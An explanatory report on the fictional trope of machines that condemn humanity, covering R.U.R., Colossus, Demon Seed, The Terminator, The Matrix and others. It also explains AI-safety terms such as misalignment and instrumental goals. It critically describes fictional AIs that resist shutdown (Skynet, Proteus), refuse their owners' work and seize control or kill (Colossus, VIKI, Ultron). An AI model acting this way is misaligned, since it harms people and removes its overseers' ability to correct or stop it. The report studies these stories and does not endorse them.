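# The "humans are the virus" trope in films and novels about AI

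## What the trope is and the terms needed to discuss it

In *The Matrix*, a 1999 film about machines that keep most of humanity inside a computer simulation, a program named Agent Smith interrogates Morpheus, a captured leader of the free humans. Smith says he has tried to classify the human species. He claims that other mammals settle into a balance with their surroundings, while people multiply until they have used up every resource and then move somewhere else. The one other organism he knows of that lives this way is a virus. "You are a plague, and we are the cure," he concludes, according to *Smith Interrogates Morpheus Transcript*, a fan's record of the scene.

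A trope is a device that storytellers use again and again. In this report, "the trope" means a story in which a machine judges humanity as a whole to be harmful, whether to the planet, to people themselves or to machines, and acts to remove or control it. Many films and novels tell such a story. Stories of artificial beings that turn on their makers go back at least to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot". The best-known recent examples of the trope are the Hollywood films *The Matrix*, *I, Robot* (2004), the remake of *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (2008) and *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015).

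Many dangerous fictional computers fall outside the definition. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills most of its crew because it believes they will endanger the mission, and it has no particular opinion of humankind. The military computer in *WarGames* nearly starts a nuclear war because it cannot tell a game from real life (Coyle and Bahr, 2026, *AI might be watching you*). A robot that despises people but keeps serving them also falls outside the definition, because it has reached the verdict without acting on it.

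### The argument the machines share

The plots differ a good deal, but the machines rely on much the same argument. It has four steps:

1. Humanity does a certain harm.
2. The thing harmed matters more than people's lives or freedom.
3. No milder remedy will work.
4. The machine is entitled to act.

If all four steps hold, the machine is entitled to remove or control humanity. The first and third are factual claims that evidence could in principle refute. The second is a claim about value, and the fourth is a claim about authority. The conclusion depends on all four, so a critic needs to refute only one. The machines usually focus on one or two steps and assume the others.

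Smith spends nearly his whole speech on the first step, which has to hold for humanity in general. This is harder to show than it looks, because a defender of humankind can accept many human failings and blame them on unusually bad people or unusually bad conditions, such as a civil war. Kidd (2021), in *Varieties of Philosophical Misanthropy*, calls these replies "confinement strategies". To block them, Kidd argues, an accuser must show that the failings are ubiquitous, meaning found almost everywhere, and entrenched, meaning too deep in human life for a little moral effort to shift. (Kidd takes both terms from the philosopher David Cooper.) Smith's comparison with a virus implies both, since nobody expects one virus to behave better than the rest or to reform. But this is an analogy, and Smith still needs evidence that humans are like a virus in these ways.

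The second step is clearest in *I, Robot*, where a central computer named VIKI uses the latest model of robot to impose a curfew on major American cities. *There Is No "I" in "Robot"* (2011), an essay on the film's idea of machine morality, quotes her defense that, to protect humanity, "some humans must be sacrificed" and "some freedoms must be surrendered". She puts the survival of the species above the lives and liberties of some of its members.

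Klaatu, the alien visitor in the 2008 film, makes an argument that assumes less. *Reel Life*, Scientific American's review of the remake, quotes him as saying, "If the Earth dies, you die. If you die, the Earth survives." Humanity dies in both cases, so anyone who cares even slightly about the Earth should prefer the second. Klaatu therefore doesn't have to argue that the Earth is worth more than people. He does need the third step, because his argument fails if people could change their ways so that both they and the Earth survive.

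A scientist named Barnhardt challenges Klaatu on this point in an exchange that appears in Moviefone's *The Day the Earth Stood Still (2008)*. Barnhardt pleads that there must be alternatives, and that surely the visitors have some technology that would help. Klaatu replies that technology is not the problem: "You lack the will to change." This is a prediction about human behavior, and people could prove it wrong by behaving differently. It is also Kidd's entrenchment, used here in a different step of the argument.

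The machines give the least support for the fourth step. Smith appeals to evolution, telling Morpheus that humans have had their time, like the dinosaurs, and that the future belongs to the machines. At best, this predicts that the machines will win, which doesn't give them the right to. VIKI says she is guided only by the laws her makers gave her. That at least identifies a source of authority, though her makers would hardly recognize her interpretation of those laws. Klaatu acts for a group of other civilizations that Earth's inhabitants had no say in appointing.

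### Three charges and two remedies

In this report, a charge is what the machine accuses humanity of. The three charges are harming nature, for example by ruining ecosystems and causing the loss of species; harming humanity itself, above all through war; and threatening the machines, usually by trying to switch them off. The machine's remedy is either removal, which means killing people, or control, which means ruling them for a stated good.

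| Machine | Film | Charge | Remedy | Who gave the machine its goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Smith | *The Matrix*, 1999 | Harm to nature | Removal in his speech, mostly control in practice | The machines that run the simulation |
| VIKI | *I, Robot*, 2004 | Harm to humanity itself | Control, with some killing | Her human makers, through the Three Laws of Robotics |
| GORT, with Klaatu as judge | *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, 2008 | Harm to nature | Removal | The alien civilizations that sent Klaatu |
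| Ultron | *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, 2015 | Harm to humanity itself and, in part, to the Earth | Removal | Tony Stark and Bruce Banner, who wanted a global defense program |

The machines in *The Matrix* keep billions of people alive in captivity and want to destroy only Zion, the refuge of the free, although Smith, who works for them, talks as if humans should be exterminated. According to Tropedia's *The Matrix*, Smith leads the Agents, programs that oppose the humans who have broken out of the simulation. His job is to police those humans, but the theory that humans are a virus is his own, and he presents it to Morpheus as a personal revelation.

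*The Day the Earth Stood Still* is a borderline case because a living being, the alien Klaatu, judges humanity, and his robot GORT makes no judgment of its own. GORT is a metal giant that breaks up into billions of tiny machines and consumes whatever people have built. The film belongs here because a machine carries out the removal of humanity and because Klaatu's reasoning is so close to Smith's.

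Ultron's complaint against humanity is mainly about violence, though people often remember him as an environmental villain. They are partly right, because he believes he must wipe out humanity to save the Earth. But he vows to achieve "world peace" through mass extinction, according to the studio's own summary in Disney+'s *Marvel Studios' Avengers*. When he first meets the heroes, he tells them "You're all killers", a line that Shmoop's *Avengers* lists among the film's quotations on justice and judgment.

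None of the four is based mainly on the charge that people threaten machines. The familiar example of that charge is Skynet, the military system in *The Terminator*, which starts a nuclear holocaust after its operators try to "pull the plug", as Coyle and Bahr put it.

The charge should also limit the remedy. A machine that accuses humanity of endangering itself has a reason to stop at control, since killing everyone would complete the harm it objects to. VIKI observes that limit, though few others. A machine that speaks for nature has no such reason to stop. Ultron is an exception, because he complains that people kill each other and then proposes to kill nearly all of them. His plan makes a little more sense if "humanity" can outlive most of the people in it. In another line that Shmoop quotes, Ultron asks, "How is humanity saved if it's not allowed to evolve?", and Shmoop's commentary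 takes him to want to improve the species by destroying most of it.

### Ecocentrism and misanthropy

Two ideas from philosophy lie behind the machines' verdicts, and neither leads as directly to killing as the films suggest.

Ecocentrism is the view that ecosystems and species have value apart from their use to people. *Environmental Ethics*, an encyclopedia overview, presents it alongside anthropocentrism, which centers on human beings, and biocentrism, which centers on life. A thought experiment by the Australian philosopher Richard Routley shows the view's appeal. If the last person on Earth destroyed every other living thing, it would seem wrong, even though no human would be left to suffer for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002) traces much of the tradition to the American forester Aldo Leopold, under whose "land ethic" an act is right when it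 tends to preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the community of living things.

Read strictly, Leopold's rule comes close to Smith's conclusion, as philosophers noticed long before the film. If the good of the whole requires culling deer, and people belong to the same community as the deer, the rule seems to apply to people too. Peped's *Extract 1*, a text on ethical theories and the environment, describes how critics turned this reasoning against J. Baird Callicott, who developed Leopold's ethic. Tom Regan, a defender of animal rights, called the result "environmental fascism", and Callicott later revised his position. Arne Næss, the Norwegian founder of deep ecology, distanced himself from the land ethic because he also feared the politics of subordinating individuals to the whole. Ecocentrism therefore supplies only the first step of the machines' argument, that forests and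 species have value of their own. Many people who accept this step reject the second, that this value outranks human lives.

Misanthropy is a negative moral judgment on humankind as a whole. Jonathan Swift, whom Kidd quotes, detested "that animal called man" but heartily loved John, Peter and Thomas. Several recent philosophers treat the judgment as essential to misanthropy and hatred as optional, although the dictionary defines the word as hatred. *Virtuous Misanthropes* (Halwani 2024) compares humanity to a student who repeatedly fails her assignments. A teacher can see the failure and respond by helping her. Kidd distinguishes four main ways of responding to the judgment. The Enemy of Mankind wants to harm people, the Fugitive tries to escape them, the Activist works to change them, and the Quietist finds a way to accommodate to the world as it is. Only the first has to be violent. A machine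 could therefore agree with Smith's entire indictment, and that agreement alone would give it no more reason to attack people than to move away from them.

VIKI tests this more tolerant picture. "You are so like children," she tells the detective who confronts her, meaning humankind in general, and she seems to blame people's failures on weakness more than wickedness. Halwani calls this the sympathetic outlook and thinks it is a good basis for virtue. But he adds that a truly sympathetic misanthrope also sees himself as needing help, which protects him from contempt and paternalism. VIKI does not see herself that way. Unlike human misanthropes, most fictional machines judge humanity from outside.

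### Terms from AI safety

The remaining terms concern how a machine comes to do harm in the first place, whatever it thinks of people.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Ultron is misaligned because Stark and Banner wanted a program to defend the world, but Ultron set out to depopulate it. GORT does what the civilizations behind it want, so it is not misaligned, but it threatens humanity because it serves those civilizations rather than humans.

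A misspecified goal is one written so that meeting it literally defeats its author's purpose. For example, a planet without people would satisfy the goal of "world peace" because it has no wars. VIKI is a less clear example. The first of her Three Laws, which the film takes from Isaac Asimov's stories, forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. These two duties can conflict, and the First Law has no rule for deciding between them. VIKI resolves this by applying the law to humanity as a whole and accepting injury to some individuals. Theme Ontology's *I, Robot story*, an entry in a catalogue of themes in fiction, describes this as a misinterpretation with a result that no human would have intended or wanted, though the law's wording could equally be at fault.

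An instrumental goal is one pursued because it helps achieve another goal. Smith wants Morpheus's access codes because they will let him into Zion, and he wants Zion destroyed so that he can leave a simulation he loathes. AI researchers worry about instrumental goals such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown because these would help with almost any final goal, even one that sounds harmless.

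Finally, an AI is indifferent if its goal gives human survival no weight, for or against. An AI told only to raise a factory's output might drain a town's water supply without holding any view of the townspeople. Such a system could be as deadly as Ultron, but it would make no indictment of humanity, and none of the four steps describes its reasoning.

### Why the trope matters for AI

People who hear that AI might be dangerous tend to ask why a machine would want to hurt anyone. In the trope, the reason is that the machine has examined humanity and found it guilty. That answer is easy to remember, and audiences know the motive from human quarrels. Scientific American's review of the Klaatu film offers a conjecture about why such an answer might stick. The review argues that most people tolerate uncertainty badly and fill the gaps in their knowledge with myths, which in an age of science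 come from science fiction.

The films' reach is easier to establish. *Age of Ultron* grossed more than $1.4 billion, *I, Robot* about $353 million and the 2008 remake of *The Day the Earth Stood Still* about $233 million. Journalists still refer to these stories when AI is in the news. In July 2026, Associated Press film writers Coyle and Bahr published a selection of AI films and what they "said about the world", and mentioned *Age of Ultron* in their opening lines.

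Whether the trope is right about why machines would attack makes a practical difference. If they would attack because humanity has behaved badly, people could protect themselves by behaving better, and Klaatu's warning to mend our ways would be sound advice about AI. But better behavior wouldn't help if the danger comes from a misspecified goal or from a system that gives no weight to people. Preventing harm would then be up to those who build the system and decide what it is for.

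## Machines that judge humanity in fiction, 1920 to 1998

For fifty years after *R.U.R.*, fictional machines condemned humanity for exploiting robots or fighting wars, but rarely for harming nature. That charge appeared in a cluster of works between 1972 and 1977, and the older charges continued alongside it. The eight stories in the table show the change. They are a selection, so they can roughly date the new charge but can't show how common it became.

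| Story | Charge | Remedy | Who set the goal | Does the story side with the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.*, 1920 | Exploiting robots and living off their work | Removal | The robots | With part of the accusation only |
| "With Folded Hands", 1947 | Harm to humanity itself, implied | Control | A human inventor | No |
| *Colossus*, 1966, filmed 1970 | Harm to humanity itself, through war | Control, with mass killing | The US government and its chief designer | No, though the machine does end war |
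| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", 1967 | Giving a machine a mind and no freedom | Removal of all but five people, whom it tortures | The machine | No |
| *The Sheep Look Up*, 1972 | Harm to nature | Removal of 200 million people, proposed only | A human scientist | Only as satire |
| *Casshan*, 1973 | Harm to nature | War on humanity | A human scientist | No |
| *Demon Seed*, 1977 | Harm to nature | Refusal to work, then control of one woman | The machine, against its owners' orders | With the refusal, at least |
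| *The Terminator*, 1984 | Threatening the machine | Removal | The machine, which the US military built for defense | No |

### The robots' manifesto

The robots in Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* are made of artificial flesh, not metal. A factory on a remote island produces them and sells them around the world as laborers and soldiers. By the second act, women have stopped having children, and newspapers report that robot troops in a Balkan war have killed more than 700,000 civilians. Then the mail boat arrives carrying only leaflets. Domin, the factory's director, reads one aloud, in which the robots proclaim man "our enemy, and an outlaw in the universe."

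According to the manifesto, robots are stronger and more intelligent than man, and man is their parasite. Its orders are to kill every man and woman, preserve "factories, railways, machinery, mines and raw materials," and destroy everything else. After that, the robots must go back to work.

Čapek's robots call humans parasites, an earlier version of Agent Smith's charge that they are a virus. But the robots accuse humans of living off robot labor, while Smith accuses them of consuming the planet. The robots' list of things worth saving doesn't include nature. A year after their victory, they boast that they have mined a billion tons of coal and are running nine million spindles day and night, and they have no room left for what they have made. This is fairly close to the behavior Smith would later condemn in humans.

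The robots also apply their charge inconsistently. Their leader, Radius, complains before the revolt that people "do nothing but talk" and give orders. When the robots storm the factory, he spares one man, the builder Alquist, because Alquist "works with his hands like the Robots." If the crime is living off others, Alquist is innocent, and so was everyone else who worked. By sparing him, Radius admits that the failing is not, in Kidd's terms, ubiquitous. But Radius never wanted only fairness. When offered authority over other robots, he replies that he wants to be master over people. In the epilogue, Alquist asks why the robots destroyed humanity, and Radius answers that slaughter and domination are necessary "if you would be human beings. Read history." By then he is following humanity's example as much as punishing it.

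The humans besieged in the factory argue about what caused the revolt. Dr. Gall, one of the scientists, confesses that he secretly changed the robots' design because Domin's wife, Helena, wanted them to have souls and thought that robots more like humans could not hate people. "Nobody can hate man more than man," Domin tells her. Seton Hill University's *RUR*, a summary of the play, attributes the manifesto to one of these altered robots. But Gall altered only a few hundred robots, about one in every million. Busman, who keeps the company's accounts, instead blames the number that the factory produced to meet demand. Alquist blames everyone present, himself included, for destroying mankind in the name of profit and progress.

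The play gives Alquist's accusation a good deal of support, since governments wanted robot armies and shareholders refused to limit production even as births declined. But it doesn't support the robots' remedy. Helena has burned the only instructions for making robots, and the robots have killed everyone who might have rediscovered the method. The robots cannot reproduce, and eight million of them die in a single year. The one hopeful sign is a pair of robots who are each willing to die for the other. Alquist calls them Adam and Eve and lets them go.

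### Protection that becomes confinement

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science-Fiction, 1947), robots called humanoids come to the town of Two Rivers as a business offering a free trial, rather than staging an uprising. They obey a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", which resembles the laws that Isaac Asimov had been writing for his own robots. One humanoid visits Underhill, who sells an older and clumsier kind of robot, and asks him to sign over his property because "Human enterprise is no longer necessary."

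Underhill refuses, and loses his business anyway. One of his salesmen quits because a humanoid has told him he doesn't have to work any more. The bank, impressed by the humanoids' assets, stops lending to Underhill. When he runs a stop light on the way home, a humanoid police officer catches up with him. It tells him that driving is much too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid at the wheel. It also says there will be no need for police once every person is "completely supervised".

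Each of these steps follows from the Directive. Work and driving can hurt people, so a machine that must guard people from harm has a reason to take both away. The instruction to obey should limit this, but the humanoids put protection first and treat Underhill's objections as another problem to manage. The Directive is a clear example of a misspecified goal, because it gives great weight to safety and contentment and none to a person's wish to run his own life. The humanoids also say they cannot injure anyone "unless to prevent greater injury to another," a rule that anticipates VIKI's defense in *I, Robot*.

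The humanoids never accuse humanity of anything, but the story still fits the trope because their inventor had already done so. He is Underhill's lodger, a ragged old man named Sledge, who once discovered a new physical force on his home planet, Wing IV. Schlock Value's *With Folded Hands* (2021), a review of the story, recounts that the discovery set off a world war that devastated the planet. Sledge then built the humanoids to protect people from themselves. He had decided that people could not be trusted with their own safety, and the machines enforce that judgment more thoroughly than he intended.

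He spends the story trying to undo it but fails. The humanoids then operate on his brain, and he no longer believes that he invented them. Underhill sees the result and hastily assures the humanoids that he is perfectly happy. Although nobody has died of it, the ending makes clear that Williamson regards this as a horror.

### Peace on a computer's terms

By the 1960s, the judge was usually a single large computer, and the evidence against humanity was usually nuclear war. Joseph Sargent's 1970 film adapted D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966). SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes the film's computer as emotionless and arrogant, unlike the neurotic HAL. Dr. Charles Forbin designs Colossus to run America's nuclear defenses. Soon after he switches it on, it detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian. The two machines develop a common language from mathematics, merge, and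 address the world as the voice of "World Control".

In the speech that RetroZap's *Colossus* records, the computer says that its makers built it to prevent war and that it has done so. "I will not permit war," it says. "It is wasteful and pointless." It tells those who mind losing their freedom that its rule is "not as bad as to be dominated by others of your species". That line appears in USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007), a comic series on film villains by the AI researcher David Pynadath.

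Colossus's case for ruling humanity is better than it sounds. Most of the machines in these stories compare human rule with an ideal, but Colossus compares its own rule with the likely alternative, which in 1970 was two governments with missiles aimed at each other's cities. However, Colossus uses those missiles too. University of Sydney's *Colossus 1970* (2022), a review by a skeptical viewer, lists the harm it does: the computer has generals and admirals killed, thousands die in the name of peace, and when people hesitate it sets off nuclear explosions that kill millions. A full nuclear war could have killed far more, so Colossus's rule might still be the better option if only deaths counted. Forbin has a different objection, and answers "Never!" when the computer predicts that humanity will come to love it.

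Critics differ over whether Colossus does what its makers asked. The encyclopedia entry has it developing "ambitions of its own". Pynadath treats the enslavement of the world as the solution to the task Forbin set, and ends his plot summary with "Mission accomplished." The second reading fits most of what Colossus does, since a computer that controls every missile and obeys nobody is well placed to prevent war. It doesn't fit everything. Colossus also announces that it will solve famine, overpopulation and disease, according to RetroZap, and nobody had asked it to. (Overpopulation is an early hint of the concerns that would soon change the charge.)

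Forbin could not switch Colossus off because the defense engineers who built it, worried about Soviet sabotage, had made it impenetrable to everyone, a decision that seemed prudent at the time. Pynadath points out that HAL's designers, who worked for a space program, gave astronauts a way to disable its higher functions. The film ends with Colossus still in charge and no sign that humanity will get free, but Forbin has the last word, and probably few viewers hoped that Colossus would stay in power.

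An essay in CrimeReads traces the computer's role as a judge of humanity to ENIAC, the American computer of 1945. It argues that earlier robots and living statues were mostly obedient servants, but that once real computers existed, writers began to treat them as people had once treated gods, as superior beings who might see human faults clearly and demand submission. Some of the fiction supports this. Underhill, in 1947, thinks of the humanoids as the "ministering angels" of a god risen from the machine, and wonders whether there could be another Lucifer. However, *R.U.R.* included a verdict on humanity and an order to kill everyone a quarter of a century before ENIAC. The invention of the computer therefore can't be the origin of the verdict, though it may explain why a single remote intelligence replaced a crowd of rebellious workers.

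### AM and plain hatred

Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" starts from nearly the same situation as *Colossus*. American, Soviet and Chinese military computers link up during a third world war and become one conscious machine, AM. It kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive underground. By the time the story opens, it has tortured them for more than a century.

AM resents its makers because they gave it an immense mind, which it can use for very little, and no way to leave the place where they built it. Čapek's robots have a similar complaint about their makers. But AM never argues that its cruelty protects anything good, or considers whether a milder remedy would work. It wants people to suffer, and it spares the five survivors so that it will have someone to punish.

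AM hates humanity intensely but barely judges it, whereas a misanthrope can judge humanity without hating it. AM doesn't care what the five survivors were like before the war or whether they helped build AM. Ellison gives readers no room to side with it. When one prisoner, Ted, kills the other four out of mercy, AM turns him into a soft, shapeless creature that cannot harm itself, and slows his sense of time to prolong his suffering.

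### The ecological charge

The English novelist John Brunner wrote three long near-future novels in which computers assess humanity. Between 1968 and 1972, the problem the computers assess shifts from war toward ecology. In *From Technique to Critique*, an article in *Science Fiction Studies*, Stern (1976) reads the three novels as sharing a common subject, the relations between the overdeveloped American economy and the rest of the world.

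In *Stand on Zanzibar* (1968), a computer named Shalmaneser rejects reports about Beninia, a poor African country whose people live in peace, because everything else in its memory indicates that human beings are warlike. A sociologist, Chad Mulligan, works out the problem by talking with the computer. Beninia is peaceful because one of its peoples, the Shinka, carry a mutation that makes their bodies give off a substance that suppresses aggression. Shalmaneser was wrong about Beninia, but this explanation gives it little reason to change its judgment of the rest of humanity.

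In *The Jagged Orbit* (1969), a cartel of arms dealers called the Gottschalks tells a computer to maximize weapons sales. The computer does not condemn humanity, but the best way to meet its target is to make people as hostile to one another as possible, and it foresees that this will destroy technological civilization in less than twenty years. It travels through time to try to reconcile its sales target with human survival. Stern reports that it breaks down before it finds an answer.

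*The Sheep Look Up* (1972) adds an ecological charge against humanity. Pollution has made the United States almost unlivable. Pests resist pesticides, the drinking water carries disease, and the sun rarely shines on Los Angeles. Dr. Thomas Grey, whom Brunner calls "among the most rational men alive", has been building a computer simulation of the world for a corporation that makes both baby food and napalm. As conditions worsen, he uses it to look for a way to save the environment. He presents the result on a television talk show, between news bulletins about the country's collapse, saying that people can restore the balance of the biosphere "if we exterminate the two hundred million most extravagant and wasteful of our species."

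The United States had a little over 200 million inhabitants at the time, so the figure clearly refers to Americans. Grey adds that the country has in a sense already begun, and the bulletins support him with reports of Americans killing one another.

This is the most carefully limited verdict of the eight, so it falls just outside the trope. Grey's computers single out the people who consume the most rather than condemning humanity, which is a confinement strategy in Kidd's sense. They also only calculate the answer to a man's question. A man announces the result, and no machine acts on it.

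Stern calls Grey's speech Brunner's variation on Jonathan Swift's advice to the starving Irish in *A Modest Proposal* (1729). Swift recommended that the poor sell their babies as food, and expected readers to recoil and then ask who had brought the poor to such a state. Grey's proposal works in a similar way. Its claim that the richest people do disproportionate damage is serious, while its remedy shows what happens when a technician uses a formula to answer the question of who is to blame. Stern contrasts Grey with Austin Train, a scientist who gives up his career, comes to see pollution as a sin and preaches restraint at his own televised trial. Brunner plainly sympathizes with Train, though a bomb kills Train before he can finish speaking.

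Stern explicitly connects Brunner's novel with the politics of its time, which suggests that the machine's charge against humanity came from current events. He likens Train to Barry Commoner, an American biologist who by 1970 was one of the environmental movement's best-known voices. Train's followers begin as environmental protesters and end as armed guerrillas, which reminds Stern of the course the antiwar movement took in the 1960s. The war also appears in the novel, where American defoliants have turned Southeast Asia into desert. Stern describes the book as an intensified version of the present and an alternative history of the 1970s.

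In *Casshan*, a Japanese animated television series of 1973, a scientist named Dr. Azuma builds a robot to help clean up pollution. Lightning brings the robot to life, and it decides to end pollution by eliminating the polluters. It raises a robot army and makes war on humankind, and Azuma's son gives up his human body to fight it. The robot's error is hard to classify because of the lightning. The robot may have reasoned from "end pollution" to "end people", which would mean Azuma gave it a misspecified goal, or the lightning may have damaged it, which would make the error bad luck. The series presents the son as in the right. Of the eight machines, this one comes closest to Smith, because it accuses people of ruining nature and attacks them all for it.

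### Proteus and the seabed

*Demon Seed*, Donald Cammell's 1977 film of a novel by Dean Koontz, is about a supercomputer called Proteus IV. According to a retrospective in Frame Rated, a film review site, mining companies, financial firms and the military have paid for the computer. They have left its designer, Dr. Alex Harris, a fifth of its time for research, which Proteus uses to cure leukemia within four days. Its owners then want an efficient way to mine metals from the ocean floor. Proteus replies that killing billions of sea creatures "to satisfy man's appetite for metal is insane."

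Proteus puts the point more harshly in a line quoted in McKenzie's *Enter the Blue Void*: "I refuse to assist you in the rape of the Earth." It also seizes a communications satellite and makes its case on television. *Evil AI @ The Movies* (Pynadath, 2008) reproduces part of the speech, in which Proteus contrasts its owners' interest in cobalt and manganese with its own concern for "the uncertain future of your seashores, deserts, mountains" and for the public's children.

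Proteus begins as a conscientious objector. It refuses to do harm and appeals to the public, which are about the mildest remedies a machine with an ecological complaint could choose. But it knows that its owners will shut it down for disobeying, and it wants to survive. Through a forgotten terminal, it takes over the computerized house where Harris's estranged wife, Susan, lives. It imprisons her, kills a colleague of Harris's who comes to help, and forces her to bear a child that will carry its mind in a human body. Frame Rated explains that people would find it harder to destroy a living child than to switch off a machine. By this point, Proteus's reasoning no longer includes the seashores or any concern for other people's children. When Susan resists, it tells her that it would let ten thousand children die to ensure the birth of its own.

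BAMPFA's *Demon Seed* (2003), a film archive's program note, describes Proteus as deciding that "Man with a capital M is a menace" because emotion, not reason, drives him. Proteus thus judges humanity in general, and *The Matrix* would later make that charge famous. But Proteus never attempts the usual remedy, which is to remove or rule humankind for nature's sake, and its violence serves its own survival.

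McKenzie argues that the film is also critical of its human characters. Harris's team gave laboratory apes leukemia to cure a human disease, and people generally accept such killing because they rank apes below themselves. Proteus is more intelligent than any human, so McKenzie asks whether it may use people in the same way. The comparison should trouble anyone who defends the experiments by intelligence alone. It doesn't excuse Proteus, who condemned the killing of sea creatures for someone else's benefit and then treated Susan no better.

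The film leaves the question open. Susan wants the child dead until Harris peels away its metal shell and finds a girl underneath, and then neither parent can kill her. The girl says "I'm alive" in Proteus's voice. McKenzie considers the ending ambiguous, while Frame Rated calls it "either chilling or hopeful" and raises the possibility that a machine might be at least as good a gamble as leaving the future to people.

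Neither of them connects the seabed plot with the environmental movement. SF Encyclopedia's entry on *Demon Seed* likewise places Proteus in a tradition of disobedient computers, alongside Colossus and HAL. Stern's case for *The Sheep Look Up* is based on Brunner's text, but the link between *Demon Seed* and the environmental movement is inferred from the date and from what Proteus says.

### Skynet's self-defense

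In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, explains that the American military trusted a new defense computer, Skynet, to run everything. It came to see all people as a threat, allies as well as enemies, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. Skynet does not condemn humanity for exploitation, war or pollution, the charges that writers could already choose from by 1984. The 1991 sequel explains why it saw people as a threat. When Skynet becomes self-aware, its frightened operators try to shut it down, and it launches its missiles at Russia because it knows the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home.

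Skynet doesn't need to think that people are wicked, because it would have the same motive to attack good people who could turn it off. Its factual claim is also unusually well supported, since the people in charge really were trying to shut it down. Its weakness is the third step of the shared argument, the claim that no milder remedy will work. A handful of operators threatened Skynet, and it responded by killing some three billion people, nearly all of whom had never heard of it.

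## Agent Smith's speech in The Matrix, 1999

The machines in *The Matrix* have a history much like Skynet's. They won a war against their makers, but kept the losers alive as a source of power. Agent Smith's speech is strange coming from a machine, because the machines live off the species he calls a plague.

### The interrogation

Smith and two other Agents are holding Morpheus in a military building inside the simulation, and they have given him a serum to make him reveal the access codes for Zion's mainframe. His crew, on their ship in the real world, argue over whether to kill him before he talks. In Scraps from the Loft's *The Matrix (1999)*, a fan-made transcript of the film, Smith addresses Morpheus three times, with scenes of the crew in between, and Morpheus never answers him.

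Smith first explains that the machines' original Matrix was a perfect world in which nobody suffered. People refused to accept it, and "entire crops were lost." Some machines blamed the programming language, but Smith decided that people need misery to believe in what they see. He says this is why the machines rebuilt the simulation as a copy of the late twentieth century. He then gives the virus speech. Afterward, he asks why the serum isn't working, and Agent Brown suggests that they may be asking the wrong questions.

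Smith sends the other two Agents away, takes out the earpiece that connects him to them, and promises to be honest. He hates the Matrix, which he calls a zoo and a prison. He can't stand the smell, "if there is such a thing," and feels it has somehow infected him. He wants the codes so he can finally leave. *Smith Interrogates Morpheus Transcript* says the scene reveals "a philosopher and a frustrated man" behind the computer-like manner the Agents share.

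### The speech, claim by claim

Smith's first claim is that humans are "not actually mammals." His reason is that every mammal "instinctively develops a natural equilibrium" with its surroundings, and humans do not. If both premises were true, the conclusion would follow. But the argument runs just as well in the other direction. Humans are mammals, so if they don't reach an equilibrium, then not every mammal does, and Smith has found an exception to his own rule. (Whether other mammals behave as he says is a question for ecologists.)

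The word "instinctively" also weakens what sounds like a moral condemnation of humanity. A species is hardly to blame for lacking an instinct, just as a deer deserves no credit for keeping its numbers in balance by instinct. Smith is describing something closer to a defect than a moral failing.

Smith then makes the speech's central factual claim, that people use up one area after another. He applies it to all humans at all times, gives no examples, and makes no exceptions for people who have lived in one place for thousands of years.

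Smith then compares this pattern to a virus, and within a few seconds he also calls humanity a disease, a cancer and a plague. These accusations differ, because a virus enters the body from outside, while a cancer grows from the body's own cells. If people are a cancer, they began as part of the planet's life, which Smith denied when he said they weren't mammals.

Smith ends by claiming that machines are the cure. The medical language supplies most of the argument he leaves out. Nobody weighs a virus's interests against the patient's or looks for a compromise with it, and a doctor doesn't need its permission to begin treatment. A listener who accepts the comparison therefore also accepts that the planet matters more than people, that nothing milder will work, and that the machines may act. If Smith had said only that people use too many resources, he would have had to argue for each of these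 claims separately.

### How the speech fits the story

The real world that Morpheus shows Neo earlier in the film is a dark ruin, with no sign that nature has recovered under the machines, which Smith calls the cure. The machines haven't got rid of humans either. They grow people in what Morpheus calls "endless fields" and feed the liquefied dead to the living. Čapek's robots called man a parasite for living off their labor, but the word would better suit the machines in *The Matrix*, which live off human bodies.

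The people of Smith's own time also cannot do what he accuses them of. Nearly all of them lie in pods and consume only simulated goods. The free ones live in Zion, the one place Smith wants to destroy, deep underground near the Earth's core, where it is still warm. The crew of Morpheus's ship eat a paste of single-celled protein. Zion's ecological footprint may well be among the smallest of any human city in fiction.

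The best evidence for Smith's charge is the darkening of the sky, which he doesn't mention. Morpheus admits that nobody in his crew knows who started the war, "But we know that it was us that scorched the sky." People hoped to cut off the solar power that the machines then ran on. Blotting out the sun would do more damage to living things than ordinary consumption. But people did it in a war against Smith's own side, the machines, when they thought they were losing, which is a different failing from the steady multiplication he describes.

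Smith's confession gives a further reason to doubt him. He says the smell of people has infected him, and infection is also the central image of his theory. Perhaps he came to find people disgusting after noticing a pattern in human history, but it seems at least as likely that the disgust came first and he found a scientific-sounding reason for it later. He offers the theory while the other Agents are listening and admits to the disgust only when they can't hear him, which fits the second explanation. A bad motive doesn't make his facts wrong, but it suggests that new facts wouldn't change his mind. What he wants from Morpheus also doesn't depend on the state of the planet.

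### The war and the sequels

In a 1999 online session with fans, reproduced in the blog post *Q&A RELOADED* (2003), the Wachowskis, who wrote and directed the film, said that they had written the history of how the war began "in a fair amount of detail" and hoped to tell it in an animated series. They told that history in "The Second Renaissance", a two-part short in *The Animatrix*, a 2003 collection of animated films.

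In the short, people build robots to do their work and grow idle and vain. A servant robot called B1-66ER kills its owner, who was planning to scrap it, and pleads self-defense at its trial. The court orders its destruction, and governments then try to destroy robots everywhere. The surviving robots establish their own country, Zero One, whose economy soon outdoes those of the human nations. Its ambassadors ask to join the United Nations, but the human governments refuse and blockade Zero One. Human forces then attack it with nuclear weapons, and the humans darken the sky when they start losing the war. The machines still win, and their representative comes to the United Nations to accept humanity's surrender, then sets off a bomb that destroys New York.

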